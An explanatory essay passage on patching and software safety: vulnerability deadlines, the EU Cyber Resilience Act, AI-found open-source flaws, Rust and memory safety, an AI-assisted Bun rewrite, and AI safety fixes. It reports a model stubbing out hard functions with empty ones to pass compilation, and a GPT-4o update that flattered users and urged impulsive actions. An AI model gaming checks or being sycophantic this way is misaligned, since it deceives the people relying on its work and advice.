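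Edwards concludes that binding directives are improving agencies' performance. He may well be right, but the comparison does not establish it, because agencies differ from other organisations in more than their legal duties. They tend to be large, and his data show that larger organisations fix KEV flaws faster. A comparison of the same agencies before and after the directive would be more persuasive.

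Government bodies as a whole, including state and local ones, were among the slowest organisations in the data. This detail supports him, because it suggests that the federal agencies' better record does not come from the public sector being generally quick. But state and local governments are often smaller and poorer, so they are not a very good control group either.

Being on the KEV list might also speed up patching by organisations with no legal duty to patch. Half of KEV detections were gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. But the KEV flaws were more severe, with nearly 60% rated critical against 30% of the rest. Among medium-severity flaws, the list made almost no difference to speed. Operators fixed critical flaws on the list 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws, perhaps because of the listing, or perhaps because of the attacks and news coverage that led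 to it.

A deadline also doesn't give staff more time. If the council's staff can fix 20 flaws and 25 arrive, an order to fix five of them first will get those five fixed and leave five others waiting. That is worthwhile if the five are the dangerous ones, but a study that covers only flaws with deadlines will show the improvement and not the delay to other flaws.

### Duties on manufacturers

Some machines have no operator who can patch them. When Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet on 24 April 2014, 56% of the machines vulnerable to Heartbleed were embedded devices. They identified more than 70 kinds of vulnerable device and software package, including firewalls, printers, security cameras and a till system for pizza restaurants. Many of these devices' owners probably had no patch to install then, so an email or a deadline would not have helped them.

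The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, puts the duty on the manufacturer instead. It covers most hardware and software products that connect to another device or a network. Some products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and cars, are exempt. The act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and the adopted text applies it in stages:

- From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report a flaw in their product that attackers are actively exploiting. They have 24 hours for a first warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice.
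- From 11 December 2027, they must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period and provide security updates free of charge. The support period must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

The second stage also requires automatic security updates by default where they suit the product, with a way for users to switch them off. Manufacturers must supply security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. That would help operators follow the policy Di Tizio and colleagues tested, which was to install only the updates that fix known flaws.

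The act's main duties are still more than a year away, so nobody can yet measure whether it speeds up patching. They generally won't cover a camera sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it. The act also does not require a hospital to install an update the manufacturer has provided. It would help most with products like the embedded devices that had Heartbleed, and would do little for an organisation like Equifax, which had the patch but could not find the vulnerable server.

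### Patches that nobody has written yet

Emails, deadlines and automatic updates can speed up installation only once a patch exists. In 2026, the backlog of flaws that researchers had reported but developers had not yet fixed grew quickly.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 partner organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own software. It also used the model itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its count for those projects on 22 May shrinks at each stage:

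| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows do not form a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent some reports without a full check when maintainers asked it to. Those reports included 175 flaws that only the model had rated as high or critical. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

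Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The patched flaws make up 5.5% of the total if the 827 still waiting to be reported are included, and 1.2% of everything the model flagged. The 14% is the fairest measure of the maintainers, who could not fix flaws they had not been told about. The lower figures better show how much work remains, though the total used for the 1.2% includes false alarms and flaws that the model rated too severely.

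Most of the other 455 flaws had no patch to install, whereas the flaws behind Verizon's 26% already had a remedy. Someone running one of these open-source programs in May 2026 probably would not have known that it had a flaw.

Anthropic attributes the low number of repairs partly to some repairs not being counted and some flaws having been reported only recently. Finders customarily give developers 90 days before publishing a flaw. That period had ended by 20 August for every flaw reported by 22 May, so any of those flaws still unpatched after that date needs another explanation.

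Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Most of the reports are still open, so that average presumably covers only finished repairs, and it will rise if the harder repairs take longer.

Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports when some asked Anthropic to slow down. The Center for Internet Security says that backlogs of reports have forced some programmes that receive them to close, including the one run by cURL, a widely used download tool, and HackerOne's IBB.

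Companies have patched their own code much faster than open-source projects have. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, business customers used a less powerful model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this is largely because the companies were fixing their own software, while an open-source repair usually needs a volunteer and a confidential exchange of reports. A company can also assign paid staff to the job.

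The 2,100 and the 75 are not directly comparable, because the larger number includes flaws of any severity. Anthropic does not say how many flaws the companies found, so readers cannot calculate what share they fixed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in all of these figures, though outside checks give them some support. Reviewers, nearly all from independent firms, judged about 91% of the flaws they examined to be real but confirmed only 62% as high or critical severity.

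As developers catch up on repairs, operators will have more patches to install. A recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft expects its monthly totals to keep growing for some time. Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, so organisations were already falling behind before these patches began to arrive.

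Slower reporting would give maintainers more time, but someone else might find the same flaws before they are fixed. Heartbleed had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years when a Google engineer found it on 21 March 2014, and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently 12 days later. One case can't show how often this happens, but Anthropic expects other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and those models can search the same public code.

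## Removing memory-safety flaws from existing software

Software that needs fewer patches would help maintainers and operators who cannot keep up with them. This is a realistic aim for memory-safety flaws, such as Heartbleed and the Windows flaw that WannaCry exploited, because a programming language can prevent most of them.

### How a language prevents memory errors

In a *spatial* memory error, a program reads or writes outside the intended block of memory, as when the 17-character name overwrote the next byte. In a *temporal* error, the program uses a block after releasing it, when the block may already hold something else. An attacker who can choose what goes into the reused block can often take control of the program.

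Bounds checks stop spatial errors. Before the program reads item 17 of a list, it compares 17 with the length of the list and halts if the list is too short. A memory-safe language adds this check automatically. Each check takes a little processor time, but the compiler can leave out checks it can prove are unnecessary.

The older remedy for temporal errors is *garbage collection*, which Java, Python and Go use. The language's runtime periodically works out which blocks of memory the program can still reach and frees the rest, so the programmer never has to. This uses extra memory and runs at times the programmer did not choose, which is awkward in the core of an operating system or in a device with very little memory.

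Rust's compiler prevents temporal errors without a garbage collector by enforcing rules before the program runs. Every value has one *owner*, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Passing the value to another part of the program transfers ownership, and the old name can no longer be used. Other code can *borrow* the value, but not for longer than the owner keeps it. Either several borrowers can read the value at the same time, or a single borrower can change it.

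Here is a C program fragment that stores a name, frees the memory and then prints the name anyway:

```c
char *name = malloc(16);
strcpy(name, "Ada");
free(name);
printf("%s\n", name);
```

A C compiler accepts this, perhaps with a warning. The program might print "Ada", or nonsense, or part of somebody's password. The equivalent in Rust does not compile:

```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");
drop(name);
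println!("{}", name);
```

The second line moves ownership of the text to `drop`, which frees it. On the third line `name` no longer owns anything, so the compiler reports an error.

The rule against reading and changing a value at the same time prevents a common mistake. Suppose one part of a program stores the location of the third item in a list, and another part then adds an item. If the list no longer fits in its block of memory, the program copies it to a larger block and frees the old one, so the stored location now points into freed memory. Rust rejects this program because the first part is still borrowing the list when the second part changes it.

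Some code cannot follow these rules, such as code that controls hardware or calls a C library. Rust programmers put it in a block marked `unsafe`, where the compiler permits a few extra operations and the programmer is responsible for getting them right. A reviewer can at least find these blocks with a text search.

### The 70% figure

For years the usual argument for memory-safe languages was that about 70% of serious flaws were memory errors. TechSpot's *Use Rust or C#, abandon C++* gives the two best-known figures. Memory errors accounted for 70% of the CVE-listed vulnerabilities that Microsoft had fixed in Windows since 2006, and for 67% of the zero-days found in 2021 in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. In *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) write that memory errors have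 made up around two-thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and similar core software for over two decades.

These percentages have different bases (all fixed flaws, zero-days, critical flaws), so they agree less closely than they seem to. They also describe software written mostly in C and C++, so a company whose programs are all in Java should expect a much lower share. The newest figure, for Google's Android operating system, is below 20%. Android's share used to be above 70% as well, but it fell after Google changed the languages it uses for new code.

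### What a memory-safe language does not prevent

The Struts flaw at Equifax was in Java code, but Java's memory safety gave no protection because the flaw was not a memory error. Memory-safe programs can also still be exposed to memory errors, because they often depend on memory-unsafe code. Watson and colleagues point out that the runtimes of Java, JavaScript and Python are largely written in C and C++ or depend heavily on code that is. A flaw in a runtime can undo the protection for every program that runs on it.

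Even when a memory-safety protection works, it may only turn a break-in into a crash. Watson and colleagues count the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 among the harms of memory-unsafe software. A bounds check would have caught the read past the end of a list, but if the program had responded by halting, the computer might well have crashed anyway. To prevent that, developers would still have had to write code that ignored the bad file and kept running.

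### What happened at Android

Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code, while leaving most of its old C and C++ in place. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year. By 2024 the share was 24%, according to a September post by Google (2024). Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android at Google, reported in *Rust in Android* that it had dropped below 20% for the first time, though he published the post in November, before the year's count was final.

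The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell along with their share of the total, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. The number rose slightly in 2023, which Google attributes to an unusually high number of reports. In 2024, Google counted 27 by September and extrapolated to 36 for the full year. If 36 was 24% of the total, Android also had about 114 vulnerabilities of other kinds that year. Those need other remedies, though Google says memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe and easier to reach from outside.

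Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, so Google did not get this result by replacing the old code. It also worked to make that code safer during the same period and thinks this may have helped, so the entire fall cannot be attributed to the new languages.

Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. That is about 5,000 times as high, though he cautiously describes the difference as more than 1,000-fold.

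The Rust rate is based on only one flaw, but even if the true rate were five times as high, the rate in C and C++ would still be 1,000 times higher. The age of the code is a more serious objection, because people have had less time to find the flaws in the Rust code. If that code is one year old on average and flaws survive for an average of 2.5 years, the lifetime Google uses in its modelling, people would have found about a third of its flaws, and the ratio would shrink by a factor of three. Both corrections together still leave a ratio of more than 300.

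If developers chose Rust for new, self-contained components and kept C++ for tangled old ones, some of the difference may also come from the components rather than the languages. The post does not explain how Google arrived at the figure of 1,000, and a historical count may include C code written to the standards of 2008. These problems together seem unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred, but they make the exact ratio uncertain.

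The one flaw was a buffer overflow in `unsafe` code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads image files. Google found it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible gaps called guard pages, so the overflow caused a crash when it might otherwise have silently overwritten data. An attacker could not have exploited it. Roughly 4% of Android's Rust, or about 200,000 lines, is in `unsafe` blocks. Even counting only those lines, the rate is 5 flaws per million lines, which is 200 times lower than the rate for C and C++. This is decent evidence that `unsafe` Rust is not as dangerous as C.

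Rust also seems to cause fewer regressions. Teams sometimes have to roll back, or withdraw, a change after an unexpected problem. In 2024 Google rolled back Rust changes less than half as often as C++ changes, according to the Android post quoted in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Hasnain, 2024). By 2025 the rollback rate for medium and large Rust changes was about a quarter of the C++ rate. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review.

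To make this comparison fairer, Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, counted only work by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages, and checked that the pattern held over several years. But the comparison still doesn't account for what the changes were for. A change to a 15-year-old C++ service can break many programs that rely on it, while few programs rely on a new Rust component. The languages were also not assigned at random, and developers who volunteer to learn Rust may be better than average. The steady pattern across sizes and years makes a real benefit plausible, but some of the fourfold difference probably has other causes.

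### Why flaws in old code become rarer

Android became much safer even though most of its code stayed memory-unsafe. This happened because testers, researchers and attackers keep finding flaws, developers fix them, and code that nobody changes gains no new ones. If each remaining flaw has the same chance of being found in any given year, the number of flaws declines exponentially, with a constant half-life.

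Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden memory-safety flaws and the half-life is 2.5 years (both invented). Suppose too that its developers currently add flaws in new C++ code about as fast as people find the old ones, so the total stays at 1,000. They could respond in two ways:

- They write all new code in a memory-safe language and leave the old code alone. The 1,000 flaws fall to 500 after two and a half years and 250 after five.
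- They rewrite half the old code immediately but keep writing new features in C++. The total drops to 500 at once, then climbs back to 750 after two and a half years and 875 after five.

The rewrite is better at first, but after five years it has left three and a half times as many flaws. New code matters more than its size suggests because it contains most of the flaws.

Google ran a more detailed simulation, in which the program doubles in size every six years and developers take ten years to move their new work to memory-safe languages. The number of flaws fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing for a while. The simulation assumed that flaws last 2.5 years on average, a half-life of about 1.7 years. At that rate, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. The ratio is 3.4 with the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in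 free software in 2022, and four with the invented half-life above.

These average lifetimes leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, just as some repair times leave out unpatched machines. Anthropic's scans of open-source projects turned up thousands of suspected serious flaws, which suggests that many remain. AI tools could shorten the half-life if developers fix what the tools find. But a fix removes a flaw only from the vendor's current version, so a phone that stopped receiving updates in 2021 still has every flaw it had then.

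The result also depends on leaving old code alone, because developers who keep adding features written in C++ to an old program add new flaws to it. Google therefore puts much of its effort into making new Rust code work easily with existing C++, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for this in 2024.

### Protecting C and C++ that will stay

Watson and colleagues estimate that billions of lines of C and C++ are in use and say that replacing all of them is probably impossible in practice. Vendors therefore need ways to protect code they won't rewrite soon, and these methods differ considerably in cost and coverage.

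| Approach | What it covers | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language for new code | Flaws that developers would have added | Training, and connecting two languages | Old flaws last for years |
| Rewriting chosen components | Old and new flaws in those components | Engineers' time and new regressions | Everything else |
| Hardened C++ library | Out-of-bounds access through standard data structures | Rebuilding the program, some speed | Temporal errors and hand-written memory access |
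| Memory tagging | Many spatial and temporal errors | New processors | Misses some errors by chance |
| CHERI | A broad range of memory errors | New processors and adapted software | Few products have it yet |
| Automated translation | Most errors in the translated code | Testing the result | `unsafe` blocks and mistakes in translation |

The easiest way to protect existing C++ is probably to harden its standard library. Most C++ programs use lists and strings from this library, and a hardened version adds bounds checks to them, so developers only have to rebuild the program. Google began switching its own C++ code, including Chrome and the code behind its main services, to such a version. Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* quotes the company's warning that this will not make C++ fully memory-safe.

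*Retrofitting Spatial Safety to Hundreds of Millions of Lines of C++* (2024), the Google post on this work, attributes 40% of the memory-safety exploits that attackers used over the past decade to spatial flaws. Adding bounds checks to the library is a small change with a large benefit, but the checks don't prevent the other 60% of exploits, and they miss some of the 40% because programmers can still access memory directly without going through the library.

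With *memory tagging*, the processor gives each block of memory a small number, called a tag, and puts the same tag in every pointer (stored memory address) to that block. If the two tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor reports an error. Arm's version has 16 possible tags, so a stray pointer has roughly a one-in-16 chance of matching. Tagging therefore catches most errors that happen repeatedly, but an attacker may be able to learn or guess the tags.

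In CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, each pointer carries the limits of the block of memory it may reach, and the processor always refuses access outside them. Watson and colleagues rate CHERI alongside Rust as a strong form of protection and put memory tagging in a weaker category. That is unsurprising, since they include several of CHERI's designers, but the distinction is fair because memory tagging can miss a bad access by chance. An operator gets CHERI's protection only by buying new machines, and so far only early products have it.

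Rewriting selected components works best where hostile data first enters a program. According to Vander Stoep, Chromium's developers have replaced its parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data with Rust versions. These parsers read files from any website a user visits, so a flaw in them is much more dangerous than one in the bookmarks menu.

Vendors can also keep searching for flaws. In *fuzzing*, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Google (2024) reported that its free fuzzing service had helped find and fix over 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects by October of that year. Each fix still had to reach users as an update. Watson and colleagues say that the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities has stayed roughly constant for two decades despite fuzzing, code review and partial protections.

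### The argument over C++

Some people disagree that developers should leave C++. Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed the language, favours *safety profiles*, sets of rules that a compiler would enforce on code whose developers opt in. One profile might require bounds checks everywhere, and another might forbid the operations most likely to leave a pointer to freed memory.

Defenders of C++ say that it has improved a great deal, and that statistics about "C and C++" count flaws in old code and in C, a different language, against it. Profiles would let a team make a large program safer one file at a time, with its existing programmers and tools. A bank with 20 million lines of working C++ is not going to rewrite it, so a moderate improvement that the bank is willing to adopt could prevent more break-ins than a perfect one.

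Critics mostly accept this for bounds checks. They doubt that profiles can handle temporal errors, because a C++ function does not specify how long the memory it returns will stay valid. A compiler has to rely on assumptions, reject a lot of correct code, or require the programmer to add the missing information. With enough of that information, C++ would have something like Rust's borrowing rules, and old code would need extensive changes to meet them. Sean Baxter, a compiler developer who has proposed adding such rules to C++, has argued this at length.

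Watson and colleagues list memory-safe subsets of C++ among the strong techniques, so they would count a sufficiently strict profile as a proper solution. But a profile that strict may no longer be easy to apply to old code, and that ease was the main reason for wanting one. Hardening C++ is clearly worthwhile for existing programs. It is a weaker reason to start a new program in C++, particularly since Google's developers seem to get their Rust changes through review faster.

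### Why the change took so long

Memory-safety flaws have been known for decades, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay in removing them. Rebert and Kern's *Secure by Design* (2024), an account of Google's approach, traces the first report of memory-safety vulnerabilities to 1972. In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Tony Hoare recalled a 1960s compiler that checked every array index. His team later asked customers whether they wanted an option to turn off the checks for speed. They all said no because they knew how often such errors occurred in live use. Hoare was alarmed that language designers had still not learned this lesson. In 1988, the Morris worm exploited a memory-safety flaw on the early internet.

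Developers of business software moved much of their work to Java and similar languages from the 1990s on, and most programmers who use these languages hardly think about memory. Switching was harder for operating systems, browsers and small devices, because garbage collection did not suit them. Lord notes in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, written for CISA, that for a long time no memory-safe language could match the speed of C and C++. SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language, was a partial exception, but few programmers outside specialised fields such as aviation used it.

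Work on Rust began in 2006, and its first stable version came out in May 2015. That October, the Rust Core Team's *Announcing Rust 1.4* (2015) described a release with about 1,200 changes. So the lack of a practical alternative to memory-unsafe languages was a valid excuse for several decades, until about ten years ago.

The remaining delay comes partly from the amount of old code and partly from the need for new skills. A company with 500 C++ programmers has to train them or hire others, and its programmers will be slower for a while. Google's figures show that review times for Rust improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to the team's growing experience. Consumer Reports' *Memory Safety Convening Report* also lists distrust or dislike of memory-safe languages among the obstacles.

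Certification slows change in products such as medical devices, because a manufacturer that rewrites approved software may have to repeat the approval tests. Certification could also speed up change if buyers could insist on a certificate of memory safety, but Watson and colleagues say that laboratories have no agreed standard to test against. They want a standard that favours no particular technology, so that a government could, for example, require strong memory safety in all new network equipment shipped after 2034.

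They think money is the deeper problem. A vendor that rewrites a component pays now and has fewer engineers free to build new features, while the break-ins it prevents would mostly have harmed customers and strangers. A hospital that skips a patch creates the same kind of externality, but a vendor's decision affects every operator who buys the product. Buyers cannot easily reward a careful vendor either, since they cannot see which of two products has fewer flaws.

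The Android results complicate this account a little, because if Rust reduces rollbacks and review time, the vendor gains as well. Switching new code to Rust would then be worthwhile even if nobody outside the company cared about security. Companies that haven't switched may doubt that Google's experience applies to them. Google has its own compiler specialists and can spend years building tools to connect two languages, which a maker of building-access systems probably cannot.

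### The roadmap date that nobody counted

Governments have so far relied on persuasion. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* asked vendors to publish plans for moving to memory-safe languages. According to the summary in Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities*, a plan should include phases with dates and outcomes, a date after which new systems will use a memory-safe language, training for developers, and a way to handle outside code.

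CISA and the FBI wanted vendors to comply with the first version of a later guide by 1 January 2026, according to *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* (Crouse, 2024). That version, also published by the FBI's complaint centre IC3, let vendors choose between memory-safe languages and hardware that prevents the flaws. In the January 2025 revision, *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), CISA asks vendors for a roadmap "by the end of 2025" and for memory-safe languages in new product lines. The revision exempts existing products whose announced support ends before 2030.

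The guide is mainly for vendors whose software supports critical infrastructure. It is not binding, but it calls going without a published roadmap dangerous. It advises vendors to start with new code, add hardware or compiler protections in the meantime, and later rewrite parts of the riskiest components, such as those that handle encryption. This advice fits the Android evidence well.

Nobody knows how many vendors met the date. CISA doesn't enforce it or list the vendors that met it, and companies announce their progress separately, if at all. A count would be a limited measure anyway, since a vendor can publish a good plan and then not follow it. The share of new code written in memory-safe languages would be a better measure, but few vendors besides Google publish anything like it. In June 2025, CISA and the National Security Agency published a guide to the obstacles to adopting these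 languages and how to overcome them (CISA, 2025).

### Translating a whole program automatically

Watson and colleagues think the old code is probably irreplaceable because people take so long to rewrite it. In 2024 the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), which aims to automate the work. The most striking example of automated rewriting so far involves a different language and comes from a company with an obvious interest in the result.

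Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which, as in C, programmers manage memory themselves. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

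Bun regularly had memory errors. JavaScript is garbage-collected and Zig is not, so Bun's developers had to track which memory the garbage collector managed and which their Zig code had to free. The last Bun release written in Zig fixed several crashes in which the program used memory it had already freed. Some occurred when a user's code made Bun enlarge a table while another part of Bun still held a pointer into it, a mistake that Rust's borrowing rules forbid.

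Sumner first spent about three hours working with the model on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust patterns. The model then went through every data structure to work out how long each piece of memory had to last, because Rust requires this information and Zig code does not state it. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust code and two others looked for errors in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning.

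None of the code worked at first, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When told to get it to compile, the model started replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the instructions so that the copies of the model that reviewed the code rejected such workarounds. From then on, he mostly watched for repeated mistakes and corrected the process that produced them, leaving individual lines to the model.

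The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could test either version. On Linux it has 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he says nobody deleted or skipped any. At list prices the model's work would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. He estimates three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

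At the same price per line, translating a billion lines would cost about $310 million, which is not much for the software industry. But very little old C code has a test suite like Bun's, and without one nobody could tell whether the translation worked. Writing those tests might well cost more than the translation.

The translation passed every test but still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Several arose where the two languages look alike but behave differently. In Zig, for instance, code inside an `assert` check runs in every version of the program, while the Rust equivalent that the model used is left out of the released version. One such check contained code that a feature needed, so the feature failed for users but not in the developers' test builds.

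Another regression came from an old mistake in the Zig code, which could write just past the end of a list. The list was so large that real projects did not reach the end. The translation to Rust copied the mistake and also made the list far too small, so some projects did reach it. Rust did not prevent the mistake, but its bounds check stopped the program before it could overwrite anything. Zig's own checks would have stopped it too, but Bun's developers had turned them off on macOS and Linux for speed.

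Those checks did not make Bun noticeably slower. In Sumner's tests, the Rust version was 2% to 5% faster. He credits an optimisation that works across programming languages, so the figures do not measure how much bounds checks alone slow Bun. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and so also has a stake in the comparison, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Zig could do the same optimisation all along.

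Kelley has a better objection to the testing. He asks why, if the test suite was good enough to catch errors in a million lines of new code that no person had fully reviewed, it missed so many bugs in the Zig version. Part of the answer is that a translation only has to behave like the original, which a large test suite can check reasonably well even if it misses faults that both versions share. But attackers will look for flaws in behaviour the tests do not cover. Sumner says he read a lot of the code, though the change added over a million lines in 11 days, an average of more than 90,000 a day.

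Bun's developers afterwards ran 11 rounds of security review with another Anthropic tool and fixed what it found. They also fuzzed every part of Bun that reads files or code with 100 billion test inputs and made about 15 fixes as a result. Sumner says they had fuzzed the Zig version around the clock too, but Kelley says the Bun team told him they were not fuzzing anything.

The translated code is also less safe than ordinary Rust. About 4% of it is in `unsafe` blocks, similar to Android's share, but much of this directly copies how the Zig code worked. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks. According to the audit, developers could replace about 9,300 with safe code but would have to keep some 4,000, largely where Bun calls C and C++ libraries. The audit also flagged some functions that are marked as safe but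 could still cause memory errors. These are worse than `unsafe` blocks because reviewers have no reason to check them for such errors.

Even so, the early results are good. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs in the old one, and in a test that repeated the same task 2,000 times, it used 609 MB of memory, compared with 6,745 MB for the old version. These gains partly come from improvements the developers made after the translation, not just from the change of language. Prisma, a database company outside Anthropic, ran the Rust version in its own service and found it more reliable than the release it had been testing, but said the `unsafe` code still needs auditing.

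Anthropic put the Rust version of Bun into its coding tool Claude Code on 17 June, five weeks after the merge, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a software developer who looked inside the tool in July, concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices, although it had not yet appeared in a regular Bun release. These users received the safer-language rewrite through an update to a tool they already had.

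## Installing a safety fix in AI systems

People who use a chatbot in a browser, unlike Claude Code's users, don't have to install updates, because the model runs on its provider's servers and any change reaches them with their next message. This can make a safety fix for a chatbot much easier to install than a Windows patch. But the same model may also run inside other companies' products, on its developer's internal systems, and on the computers of people the developer doesn't know.

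An *AI safety fix* is a change to an AI model, its safeguards or its operation that tests have shown to reduce a specified hazard. Developers can train the model further, which changes its *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. They can rewrite the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. They can also add a *classifier*, a program that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. A new system prompt or classifier does not change the model itself, so it is usually quicker to install and undo.

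### Who can act

The work falls into six steps, much like those for a patch. Who can take each one depends on how people get the model:

- A *hosted model* runs on the servers of its provider or a cloud company, and people reach it over a network. Chatbot users normally get the current version.
- Companies that build products on a hosted model connect to it through an *API*, an interface for programs. Many of them *pin* a version, meaning that they ask for it by name so that its behaviour stays the same.
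- A customer can *fine-tune* a model by training a copy further on its own examples, such as past replies to insurance claims.
- Developers use their own models internally, sometimes before releasing them.
- Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machines.

| Step | Hosted, current version | Pinned version | Fine-tuned copy | Internal use | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
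| Specify the hazard | Provider | Provider | Provider and customer | Developer | Anyone |
| Test the fix | Provider | Provider | Customer | Developer | Anyone |
| List where the model runs | Provider | Provider and customer | Provider and customer | Developer | Nobody completely |
| Measure side effects | Provider | Customer | Customer | Developer | Each operator |
| Roll out in stages | Provider | Customer | Customer | Developer | Each operator |
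| Verify coverage and retire old versions | Provider | Provider | Provider, if it hosts the copy | Developer | Each operator |

The provider of a hosted model can do everything in the first column itself, so it has more control over the model than Microsoft has over Windows. It can also put a new classifier around pinned versions and fine-tuned copies on its own servers without waiting for the customer.

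### Specifying the hazard

A software flaw is usually in particular lines of code. An unsafe tendency in a model is harder to identify, because it may appear in one conversation in fifty, and people can disagree about whether a given answer is an example of it. The developer has to decide which behaviour counts as unsafe, in what situations, and how often it can occur before they must delay a release.

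*Sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to please users at the expense of the truth or their interests, is a good example. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study of AI systems that repair other models, treats it as giving in to a user's stated belief. The problem was broader in the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A model could stick to a correct answer when a user disagrees and still encourage an angry user to quit their job.

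The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. In one, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring used in *reinforcement learning*. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that were rated highly. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

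OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, had an entire section on it. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Equifax's 48-hour patching rule had the same weakness, since nobody checked whether staff followed it.

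Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the new version felt slightly off, though they did not call it sycophantic. The company's other tests looked good, including an *A/B test*, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of users who still had the old one. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

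The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had probably helped cause the problem, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on it. It is harder to judge how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because OpenAI does not report how many earlier updates also felt slightly off to somebody and turned out fine.

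OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Customers with fine-tuned copies still have to specify some hazards themselves, because a provider is unlikely to know, for example, what counts as a dangerous answer from a mortgage adviser's assistant.

### Testing the fix

A developer needs at least one test that it did not use while making the fix, because training can raise a score on one test without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested fixes this way in a study where AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with harmful requests. The agents worked mainly on open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and each attempt took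 about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

The researchers scored each attempt by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

(score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A fix that raises a model's share of acceptable answers from 60% to 90% closes 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. But when the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

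Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic reports that any of these fixes has gone into a released model. The closest they came was with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, agents running on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the early version's gap. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72% after its normal training, so Anthropic had little reason to replace that training with the new method. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

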